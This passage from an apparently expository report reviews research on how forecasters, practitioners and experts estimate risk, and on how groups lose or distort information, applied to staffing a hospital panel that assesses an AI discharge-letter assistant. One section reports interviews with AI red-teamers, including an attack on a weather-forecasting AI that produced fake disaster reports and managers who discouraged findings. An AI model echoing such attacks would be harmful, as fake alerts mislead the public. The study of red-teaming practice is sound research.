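Forecasting researchers do keep such records. They often compare subject experts with superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts on other questions. Few participants are frontline practitioners, so these studies are only a proxy for comparing nurses with engineers. They do show whether people who know a subject and people who are good at estimating probabilities make errors that cancel out.

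In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, not statistically significant. A separate sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

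Similar overall accuracy would still leave room for the two groups to correct each other, if one guessed too high where the other guessed too low. On AI they didn't. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
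| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Averaging those two predictions gives $4.00, which is further from the actual cost than the superforecasters' prediction. Because the two predictions were close together, averaging them reduces the squared error by only 2%, from a mean of 12.5 to 12.25.

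In all these examples, superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did. That made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about hydrogen. A panel could not have known which group to trust without already knowing how fast each technology would advance.

The direction of the error varies even within AI. In a later Forecasting Research Institute survey, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. But in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were close to the results on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a test of computer security skills. A panel that raised all its estimates of AI capability would have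 overcorrected most of these five forecasts.

In the tournament, accuracy depended more on pooling forecasts than on which group a forecaster belonged to. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and this gain was more than five times the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups. This doesn't show that mixing caused the gain, since pooling 80 experts might have worked as well as pooling experts with superforecasters. Individuals also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The pooled forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. A hospital with several months of error reports should therefore start from the recorded error rate and ask its panel what might change it.

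The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and any particular view of long-term risk. Similarly, a nurse who accurately predicts how often letters omit a dose may be no better than anyone else at predicting a rare, fatal failure.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial that allows a closer comparison because three groups forecast the same result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps for building a virus. This Hong is not the co-author of the diversity theorem. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and large language models. Nobody received instructions beyond a safety course and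 a training session on language models.

The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict it. These were the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
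|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts (30) | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virology experts (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Superforecasters' estimates were the closest and virologists' were the furthest off, although virologists knew the most about the work. One plausible explanation is that people who have practised a technique for years forget how hard it is for a beginner, but Parry and colleagues didn't test this. If this explanation is right, an experienced nurse might also underestimate how often a newly arrived doctor will misread an AI-drafted letter.

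All three groups guessed too high, so mixing them would not have helped. For the people with language models, the superforecasters guessed 16% and the virologists 40%. Giving the two groups equal weight would have produced an estimate of 28%, almost 23 percentage points too high. The superforecasters alone were about 11 points too high.

However, the comparison between the groups is weak, because the forecasts varied so much within each group that none of the differences was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the three groups stayed in the same order in just over three quarters of the samples. Of the 15 people who were most accurate on 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

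The trial's result is also imprecise, because so few people completed the tasks. Allowing for chance alone, the true success rate with language models could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. Even the top of this range is below the superforecasters' estimate of 16%, so it is fairly safe to conclude that everyone guessed too high.

The virologists predicted the size of the effect more accurately. Their medians imply that language models would raise the success rate by a third (from 30% to 40%), while the superforecasters' medians imply that the models would double it. The trial found no significant difference between its two groups. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks, and their best estimate for the core tasks was an increase of about a third, with a range from a 31% fall to more than a doubling. Comparing group medians is crude, but it suggests that the virologists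 were further off about how well beginners would do than about how much the models would help. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not show how much current ones help.

Forecasters of the laboratory trial overestimated how much models would help beginners at a bench, but participants in another survey on the same subject underestimated how well models would do on a written test. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters predicted when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The median prediction was after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, they found that models had already done it.

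The experts in that survey show how loose these proxies are. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts included heads and faculty of leading laboratories, people who attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Some do laboratory work, but their work is unlike that of a ward nurse who uses a discharge tool every day.

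### Which kinds of expertise help

DellaVigna and Pope (2016) distinguished several kinds of expertise in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They paid online workers to do a simple task under 18 conditions that used different motivations, such as money or comparison with others. About 550 people worked under each condition. The researchers told 208 academic experts the results of three conditions and asked them to predict how hard people would work in the other 15.

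Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and experts with more citations did slightly worse than those with fewer. Neither having published on the kind of motivation in question nor having run studies with the same online workers made a difference. Other experts had expected the most cited people to be clearly more accurate, and a risk panel could easily make the same mistake by deferring to its most eminent member.

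DellaVigna and Pope also collected predictions from 762 online workers from the population that did the task. Of the forecasters in these studies, these workers are the closest to frontline practitioners, because they do this sort of work in this setting. They were much worse than the academics at predicting how much people would do, but they ranked the 15 conditions by effectiveness just as well. The average correlation between an individual's ranking and the true one was about 0.4 in both groups. When each group's predictions were pooled, the correlation was 0.95 for the workers and 0.83 for the academics.

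The difference between 0.95 and 0.83 may not mean much, since there were only 15 conditions to rank and more workers than experts in the pool. It is more informative that the workers ranked the conditions better than they estimated the numbers. They tended to set all their predictions too high or too low, which makes the numbers wrong but doesn't change the order. Nurses may likewise be able to tell that a missing allergy is more common than a wrong patient name without knowing whether an allergy is missing from one letter in 50 or one in 500. A panel could ask nurses to rank the hazards, then use an audit to estimate how often one or two of those hazards occur.

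Two other methods improved accuracy regardless of occupation. One was to average several people's predictions. An individual expert's prediction was off by 8% of the average score, but the experts' average prediction was off by 5% and beat 96% of them individually. Averaging just five experts' predictions greatly improved accuracy. The other method was to select people using a trial question, since someone's accuracy on one condition predicted their accuracy on the rest. The best fifth of undergraduates and doctoral students chosen this way beat the academic experts by 15%.

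Predicting effort on an online task is quite different from predicting harm to patients, and none of the 15 results was a rare event. Still, the study gives a hospital little reason to assume that a nurse's experience or an engineer's reputation makes their probability estimates accurate.

### Combining the estimates

For decades, panels that assess industrial and natural hazards have tested experts on questions with known answers. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed 40 of these panels, with 698 experts and 586 quantities whose true values later became known. For each quantity, an expert gave a middle estimate and a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

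Cooke asked whether panels did better when their members disagreed about whether the answer was high or low. Members of such panels tended to give ranges that matched the true values better. But the averages of their middle estimates tended to be less accurate, which seems to conflict with the idea that opposite errors cancel out. A likely reason is that experts disagree most about hard questions, on which their individual errors are also large. The relationships were weak, and adding more experts had the same mixed effects.

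How a panel combined its estimates mattered far more. Cooke cites an earlier comparison covering 49 panels, which measured each error as a multiple of the true value:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average the experts' middle estimates | 1,472 times the true value |
| Combine the experts' full ranges equally, then take the middle | 3.8 times |
| Combine the ranges but give more weight to experts with better test results, then take the middle | 2.2 times |

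The enormous figure in the top row comes from a few wild estimates. Suppose four members of a five-person panel think about 5 letters in 1,000 will omit an allergy, and the fifth member thinks 500 will. The average of their middle estimates is 104. If the panel instead combines everyone's ranges, four fifths of the probability lies near 5, so the middle of the combined range is also near 5. The measure also exaggerates the problem, because a small mistake about a quantity close to zero is a huge multiple of the true value. In one case the forecast and the truth differed by a factor of about 100 million. But risk panels often estimate rates close to zero, so they face this problem more than most.

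Cooke concludes that people who want better forecasts should look for better experts rather than bigger crowds. The evidence supports testing experts, but not choosing them by occupation. The scientists on each panel usually had similar training and read the same literature, so we can't tell from the data what would happen if a panel added people who do a different job.

A panel could also ask an AI system for an estimate. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a standard set of questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. The questions also covered topics such as economic data and world events, on which a system can look up past figures,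 but no such figures exist for a new tool on a particular ward.

### What one severity rating is worth

Unlike these forecasts, which all eventually had a right answer, severity ratings usually have none, and people who do the same job can disagree widely about them. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that language models gave to invented mental health questions. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists worked alone, rating each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including how severe any harm could be and how likely it was.

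The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. A value below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor agreement.

| | One psychiatrist's rating | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| All eight factors together | 0.269 | 0.525 |

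These figures roughly indicate how much a hospital should rely on one person's rating. Suppose nurses rate severity as inconsistently as the psychiatrists did, and the average hazard scores 3. If one nurse gives a hazard a 5, the best guess at what a large group of nurses would say is 3 + 0.186 × 2, or about 3.4. If three nurses average 5, the best guess is 3.8. By the standard formula for combining raters, the hospital would need seven nurses to reach a reliability of 0.60 and 14 to reach 0.75.

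A low correlation can make disagreement look worse than it is. On the answers about suicide, which divided the psychiatrists more than almost any others, ratings differed from the average of the three by about 0.6 of a point on a five-point scale. The answers were so similar in quality that even this modest difference obscured which were worse. Ratings of hazards that range from a spelling mistake to a fatal overdose would probably correlate more strongly. The study also had only three raters, all trained in the US.

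Other evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to those three people. Stanford researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians judging whether a model's answer met a given standard agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. In the London study of antibiotics, two hospital teams' total scores for the same failures differed almost fourfold.

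Jafari and colleagues object to averaging such ratings at all. In interviews, the first psychiatrist put avoiding direct harm first, the second asked whether the answer would encourage someone to seek help, and the third wanted the answer to allow for the user's culture and circumstances. The third gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for how clearly the model stated its limits, because hardly any reminded the user that the model was an AI and not a professional. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 on this factor, the third almost always gave a 2, and the average of 3 matches neither person's view.

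This is a serious objection, because the error identity requires a true value. Averaging may help when two nurses disagree about how many patients a missing allergy will harm, since that number has a true value. But if they disagree about whether distress counts as harm, there is no true value θ, so there are no errors for averaging to cancel. A panel can partly avoid this problem by replacing severity scores with predictions it could check, such as how many affected patients would need emergency treatment. It still has to decide separately which outcomes it cares about.

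The psychiatrists also barely distinguished severity from likelihood. Their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.91, as if both reflected one overall impression of danger. Many risk registers multiply the two scores, which would count that impression twice. Asking about the likelihood of every hazard before asking about severity might keep the two judgments separate, though Jafari and colleagues didn't test this.

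One nurse's rating is therefore poor evidence of how severe a hazard is, but an unusual rating may mean she knows something the others don't. She might give a missing allergy a 5 because the ward's electronic prescribing system copies allergies from the last discharge letter, so one omission would affect every later admission. Averaging her 5 with four 2s gives 2.6 and leaves out her reason. The panel should ask her why she chose 5 before it combines the scores.

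## Whether practitioners' knowledge survives group discussion

A panel can ask a nurse why she gave a hazard a 5 only if it has her score, but many panels never collect scores and just talk until they agree. Her knowledge may be lost because she doesn't mention it, or because she does and the others don't take it into account. Psychologists have studied both problems for decades, but mostly by giving strangers an invented task, so the evidence is better on how groups in general lose information than on how engineers respond to what nurses tell them.

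### Facts that only one person knows

In a hidden profile, each member's own information favours a poor option, and only the combined information reveals the best one. Suppose an engineer, a nurse and a GP must decide whether the discharge assistant should go live next month. All three know the same two facts in its favour, and each knows one fact against it:

| | Engineer | Nurse | GP |
|---|---|---|---|
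| For: the tool did well in the supplier's tests | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| For: a clinician signs every letter | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Against: the model drops text from very long records | Knows | | |
| Against: doctors on the night shift sign without reading | | Knows | |
| Against: GP practices copy the letter's allergy list unchecked | | | Knows |
| Facts for and against | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

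If every fact counts equally, each member would vote to go ahead, but together they know two facts for and three against, so they should wait. Averaging their private opinions wouldn't help either, because all three lean the same way for the same reasons, so they have to exchange the facts themselves. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* uses the same arrangement of facts for three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty.

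Groups are bad at using information that only some members have. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, which are tasks where the information needed to make the best decision is split among group members. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that these groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the information. Researchers design these tasks to mislead people, so the figure shows how much split information can harm decisions, not how often real panels go wrong.

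Groups also spend most of their discussion time on what everyone already knows. In *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (2009), Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch measured this bias across 23 studies as a correlation of 0.69. Equal time for shared and unshared information would give roughly zero. The correlation was 0.62 for tasks with a demonstrably correct answer and 0.86 for tasks without one, though the second figure comes from only four studies. Rating hazards is usually closer to a task without a demonstrably correct answer.

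Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams shared somewhat more information when their members were alike (a correlation of 0.22). A mixed panel may therefore share less information, even though it has the most to gain from sharing.

To check whether a discussion has left out knowledge that only one member had, an organiser can ask members to list what they know before the meeting and compare those lists with the final register. It has if most of the missing items each appeared on only one person's list.

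### Why a lone practitioner is at a disadvantage

Some of this bias needs no prejudice against the nurse. Suppose anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of raising it, whatever the others do. If *k* people know the fact, the chance that it comes up is:

1 − 0.7*ᵏ*

If each member of a six-person panel has an independent 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all six has an 88% chance of coming up, and a fact known only to the nurse has a 30% chance. Adding a second nurse who knows the fact would raise that to 51%. Asking the first nurse to write a private list might help more than adding a second nurse, since it would raise the chance to 60% if it doubled her likelihood of mentioning the fact. With two nurses who both wrote lists, the chance would be 84%.

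Memory errors add to the difficulty. In the experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, members had a financial incentive to find the best option, but most groups chose a worse one, mainly because members misremembered information. Other members usually corrected a mistake about a fact they all knew, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact only one member knew. If the nurse misremembers which ward had the problem, the engineers can't correct her.

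The nurse's fact may also seem less convincing. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that information persuades people more when another group member confirms it. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) found that repeated facts swayed people's judgments even after a warning to ignore the repetition, and even when the same speaker repeated them. Five engineers who keep saying that a clinician signs every letter could therefore persuade the group more than one nurse who says once that nobody reads it.

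A second practitioner could raise, correct or confirm the fact, but only if the two share the relevant experience. A GP, for example, can't confirm what happens on the night shift. These experiments support the reasoning for adding a second practitioner to a panel, but none of them tested doing so.

In one experiment with cross-functional groups, members with no social ties to the group took part more and emphasised their own knowledge more than members who had such ties. Sharing that knowledge also improved the others' opinion of them. A nurse who knows nobody on the panel may therefore speak more freely than one who sits beside her manager.

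### Getting facts out and getting people to use them

One easy remedy is to discuss facts before opinions such as "this looks low risk to me". Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, describe two tests of this remedy by the psychologists Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt. In the first, 61% of people solved a hidden profile when they were told nothing about the other members' preferences, compared with 28% of those who were given invented ones. In the second, 40% of face-to-face groups succeeded when they exchanged facts first, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first.

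This result raises a concern about the IDEA protocol, in which members see each other's estimates before discussing them. A panel could still collect private estimates but share them only after everyone has described what they know.

Reminders and facilitators have a more mixed record. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 281 online groups to four conditions. The five decision makers in each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event, using 30 facts split among them. The groups had either no help, a single message encouraging everyone to share, an untrained human facilitator, or the language model GPT-4o as facilitator. The facilitators knew none of the facts.

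| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts raised, compared with no help | | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose raised facts favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Only the AI facilitator significantly increased the number of facts raised. It addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, for instance to say that the group hadn't heard from them yet, while the human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. But no kind of help significantly changed the decisions.

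The last two rows show why getting a nurse to speak isn't enough. Without help, 60% of groups raised facts that favoured the best city on a simple count, but only 31% chose it. Their choices depended more on what they had heard about the city that each member's own information favoured. A sign of the same problem in a risk panel is that the minutes record the nurse's warning but no score or safeguard in the risk register has changed.

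Córdova and colleagues had better results with a more active AI facilitator, which summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against an early consensus. In their experiment, 138 groups of three chose among job candidates. With the facilitator, 56.5% of groups chose correctly, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer.

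There are two reasons to expect the facilitator to help less on a real panel. In the study by Córdova and colleagues, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so groups didn't start out agreeing on the same wrong answer, whereas Alsobay's groups tended to. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the last dissenter rather than from working out the answer.

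Neither experiment tested a trained human facilitator. The brainstorming research suggests that a good one can help a group list more ideas, but that isn't evidence that the group will use them.

Another remedy is to tell the group who knows what. Nicholson and colleagues list this, along with making groups rank every option, among the few measures that improved both the exchange of information and the final decision. Changing the group's size improved neither, and training people to be more vigilant about information improved only the exchange.

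A chair could begin by saying that the nurse knows how the night shift works, the GP knows what happens to letters and the engineer knows how the model fails. It makes sense to do this for everyone because, in the experiment with isolated members, those the group saw as experts paid more attention than others did to knowledge that only another member had, though they didn't emphasise their own unique knowledge any more. An engineer whose expertise is already established may therefore be well placed to draw out what the nurse knows.

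Some panels appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict. The nurse would be a poor choice for the role if she has to work with the other members afterwards.

### Drafts, first speakers and pre-filled scores

Anchoring can start before anyone speaks, if a coordinator circulates a draft risk register or a supplier fills in the likelihood scores and asks the panel to amend them. Otherwise, the first number someone suggests becomes the anchor.

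Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic* describes the classic demonstration of anchoring, from 1974. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. That 20-point difference is about 36% of the 55-point difference between the anchors.

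If a pre-filled score had the same effect as the number on the wheel, starting a register's score at 40% instead of 10% would raise a panel's estimate by about 11 points. The effect could be weaker because panel members know something about the subject, or stronger because a supplier's figure looks more like evidence than a number on a wheel does.

Discussion doesn't reliably correct anchoring. *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts* reports that anchors influenced groups much as they influenced individuals, although discussion moved people's choices somewhat further from the anchor. A 2016 laboratory experiment found that groups were less anchored than individuals on questions of fact, but just as anchored when they estimated probabilities, which is a concern for risk panels because they often have to make such estimates.

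*The anchoring-bias in groups* (de Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu, 2018) reports three studies in which anchors influenced cooperative groups, but less so when the groups had to account for how they reached their decision. Competition between members also reduced anchoring, but encouraging it in a mixed panel would be risky, because Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams shared much more information when their members cooperated (a correlation of 0.57). Asking members to explain how they arrived at each score is safer.

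Panel members can avoid most anchors by writing down their own hazards and scores before they see a draft or hear a colleague's number. To test whether a draft's scores are influencing members, an organiser can give half of them a copy without scores. If answers cluster around the printed scores only among the members who saw them, the draft is the likely cause.

### Deferring to the best-regarded expert

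A panel may also adopt the view of its most senior member, which would be reasonable if seniority were a good guide to accuracy. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, biosecurity and ecology.

The participants briefly described their experience, then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected each person, including themselves, to answer questions about their field. Next, they answered five to ten questions with known answers, following much the same steps as in the IDEA protocol, and a trained facilitator led the discussion.

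Participants largely agreed on who the experts were. In every workshop, people with more years of experience received higher ratings, and participants' self-ratings correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94). This was true even in workshops where most people had just met and had only a summary of about a minute to judge by.

Their ratings predicted accuracy poorly. The table shows the correlation between a person's status and the size of their errors, so a negative number means that the better-regarded experts were closer to the truth.

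| Workshop | People | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and plant biosecurity, Melbourne | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant, but the workshops were small. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. Nine of the 12 are negative, and the average, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.18 both before and after discussion. Status may therefore be related to accuracy, but it would explain less than 4% of the differences in accuracy between people.

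Accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops. In the frog ecology workshop, several of the most experienced people improved substantially after hearing other views. But part of the general improvement may be due to convergence, because individual errors tend to shrink when people move towards the group's average, even if the average itself gets no better.

In five workshops, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as its most highly regarded member, or more accurate. In the risk analysis workshop, that member did slightly better than the average. The comparison favours the groups, because Burgman and colleagues used the individual's answers from before the discussion. Even so, the results give a panel little reason to replace everyone's estimates with those of its most eminent member.

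All the participants were professionals in the life sciences, so the workshops didn't compare practitioners with technical experts. They also didn't measure how far people deferred to each other, and people had little opportunity to defer because they answered privately in both rounds.

*Power, status, and learning in organizations* (Bunderson and Reagans, 2010) describes a study of intensive care units for newborns in which nurses and respiratory therapists felt less safe speaking up than physicians did, and took less part in efforts to improve care. It also reports that in management and manufacturing teams where power was unequal, members' relevant experience had little bearing on their influence. Members had more influence if they resembled those in charge in gender, ethnicity or type of work. On a panel run by engineers, this pattern would favour other engineers over frontline practitioners.

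Deference is easiest to see when a panel collects answers twice. If the second answers move towards the senior member's and nobody can name a new fact that changed their mind, rank is probably the reason. The chair can ask senior members to speak last. Bunderson and Reagans conclude that leaders who use their power for the group's benefit can reduce or reverse the harm. Burgman and colleagues recommend testing experts on questions with known answers instead of relying on reputation. Only one of the 124 people who attended the workshops refused to let the researchers use their estimates, so experts may object less than organisers fear.

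How a practitioner speaks may matter too. In *Expertise in your midst*, Loyd, Whitson and Thomas-Hunt found that experts had more influence when their style of speech matched their status, so low-status experts did better when they spoke tentatively. Teaching nurses to sound unsure would be a mistake. Loyd and colleagues suggest that low-status experts make their expertise known before they speak forcefully, and a chair can introduce that expertise for them.

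### Rank inside AI red teams

Interviews suggest that AI testers face similar pressure. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who carried out or worked closely with red-teaming of generative AI, and included 15 in the formal study. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the "blue team", which defends the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

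One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another had helped break into an AI weather forecasting system. Leaders at first thought the fake disaster reports might be useful for publicity, but later ordered the team to stop the attacks. Both testers had found and reported the fault, but their managers didn't want to hear more about it.

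These individual recollections can't show how common such pressure is, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. They do suggest that a serious failure missing from the final report but present in the testers' raw log is a sign of such pressure. Most of the testers started work only after developers had built the system, when fixes were expensive and findings were unwelcome. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend testing throughout development, though they didn't measure whether this helps.

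Outside specialists also found that their instructions limited what they could contribute. One government project invited an expert in risk and crisis management to test a chatbot but used little of the expert's knowledge of crises. The expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them.

But specialists' advice can also be wrong for an AI product. An engineer working on a therapy chatbot said that psychologists had helped train it without knowing how such models work, and that standard psychological questionnaires confused or annoyed users when a chatbot sent them. The team shortened the questionnaires in response. When a panel rejects a practitioner's suggestion, the organiser should therefore check whether the panel had evidence, such as users' reactions, or was deferring to its most senior member.

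## Staffing an AI risk assessment

A hospital that wants to assess its discharge assistant has to use this evidence to decide whom to invite. Current rules and standards leave most of that choice to the hospital.

### What rules and standards ask

In the 2023 version of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that teams vary in discipline, experience, expertise and demographic background. It also recommends consulting domain experts, users and affected communities, but lets each organisation decide how much consultation its tolerance for risk requires. Zhou and colleagues used the framework to draw up a list of roles that includes clinicians, judges and HR professionals as well as developers, technical auditors and lawyers.

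ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society. Because it is guidance, an organisation can decide whether to include frontline practitioners, such as nurses, on the assessment team.

The EU AI Act requires only some organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces the original wording. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and to organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who the system may affect, what harm it could do and how people will oversee it, but the article doesn't specify who must take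 part. A non-binding recital suggests involving representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but doesn't mention the staff who work with the system.

The duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Fazlioglu writes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the amendments also include "greater allowances" for the rights assessments, so an organisation preparing for 2027 should work from the amended text.

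A London hospital is outside the EU, and a Paris hospital probably wouldn't have to do a rights assessment for a discharge assistant either. Annex III covers systems that triage emergency patients, but it doesn't mention software that drafts discharge letters. Even where the duty applies, a hospital could probably meet it without consulting ward staff. The 2024 text, which the consultancy DATUREX (2024) reproduces, requires the EU's AI Office to write a template questionnaire to simplify compliance, which the hospital's legal department could fill in alone.

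### A panel of 272 specialists

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a think tank, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. A nurse would not have qualified on clinical experience alone, however long.

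The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and through referrals, and 163 of them took part. The other participants came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. Among those who named their type of employer, more than two thirds worked at universities or other research organisations and 4% at the companies that build the most advanced AI. Many therefore study or govern AI rather than build it, so the panelists were specialists but not all technical experts.

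The experts estimated risks but didn't have to identify them, because Saeri and colleagues gave them 24 categories that earlier research had drawn from 1,725 documented risks. Each expert rated only the categories they said they knew, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. For each category, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards and once assuming that governments and companies adopt practical, cost-effective ones. They also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors and seven kinds of organisation or person were, and judged who was responsible for acting.

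The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if no new safeguards are introduced. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts have no track record as forecasters and may be less well calibrated than people who have one. They also say that experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

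Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. But those tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, so the gap between their estimates and the panel's doesn't measure the panel's error. The outcomes won't be known until 2030.

A hospital couldn't use these ratings in its own risk register. Errors that kill one patient and errors that kill 90 both fall on the middle level of the severity scale, so most of the hospital's serious hazards would get the same score. The results for overreliance, the category that covers doctors signing letters without reading them, also depended on the question. It ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns, but 20th for severity among those who rated it. The panel judged AI users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable to nearly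 every risk, although the study gave neither group a way to join the panel.

### Staffing the hospital's panel

Health services have held mixed workshops on software hazards before. *Exploring the Notion of Hazards for Health IT* (Habli et al.) describes three one-day workshops in 2016 with 19 clinicians, 12 engineers, two researchers and one patient representative. Participants worked in groups of five with a moderator. The organisers chose people who understood both the clinical and the engineering side. Such people communicate easily, but a panel of only such people would leave out practitioners who have never assessed software, such as a night nurse.

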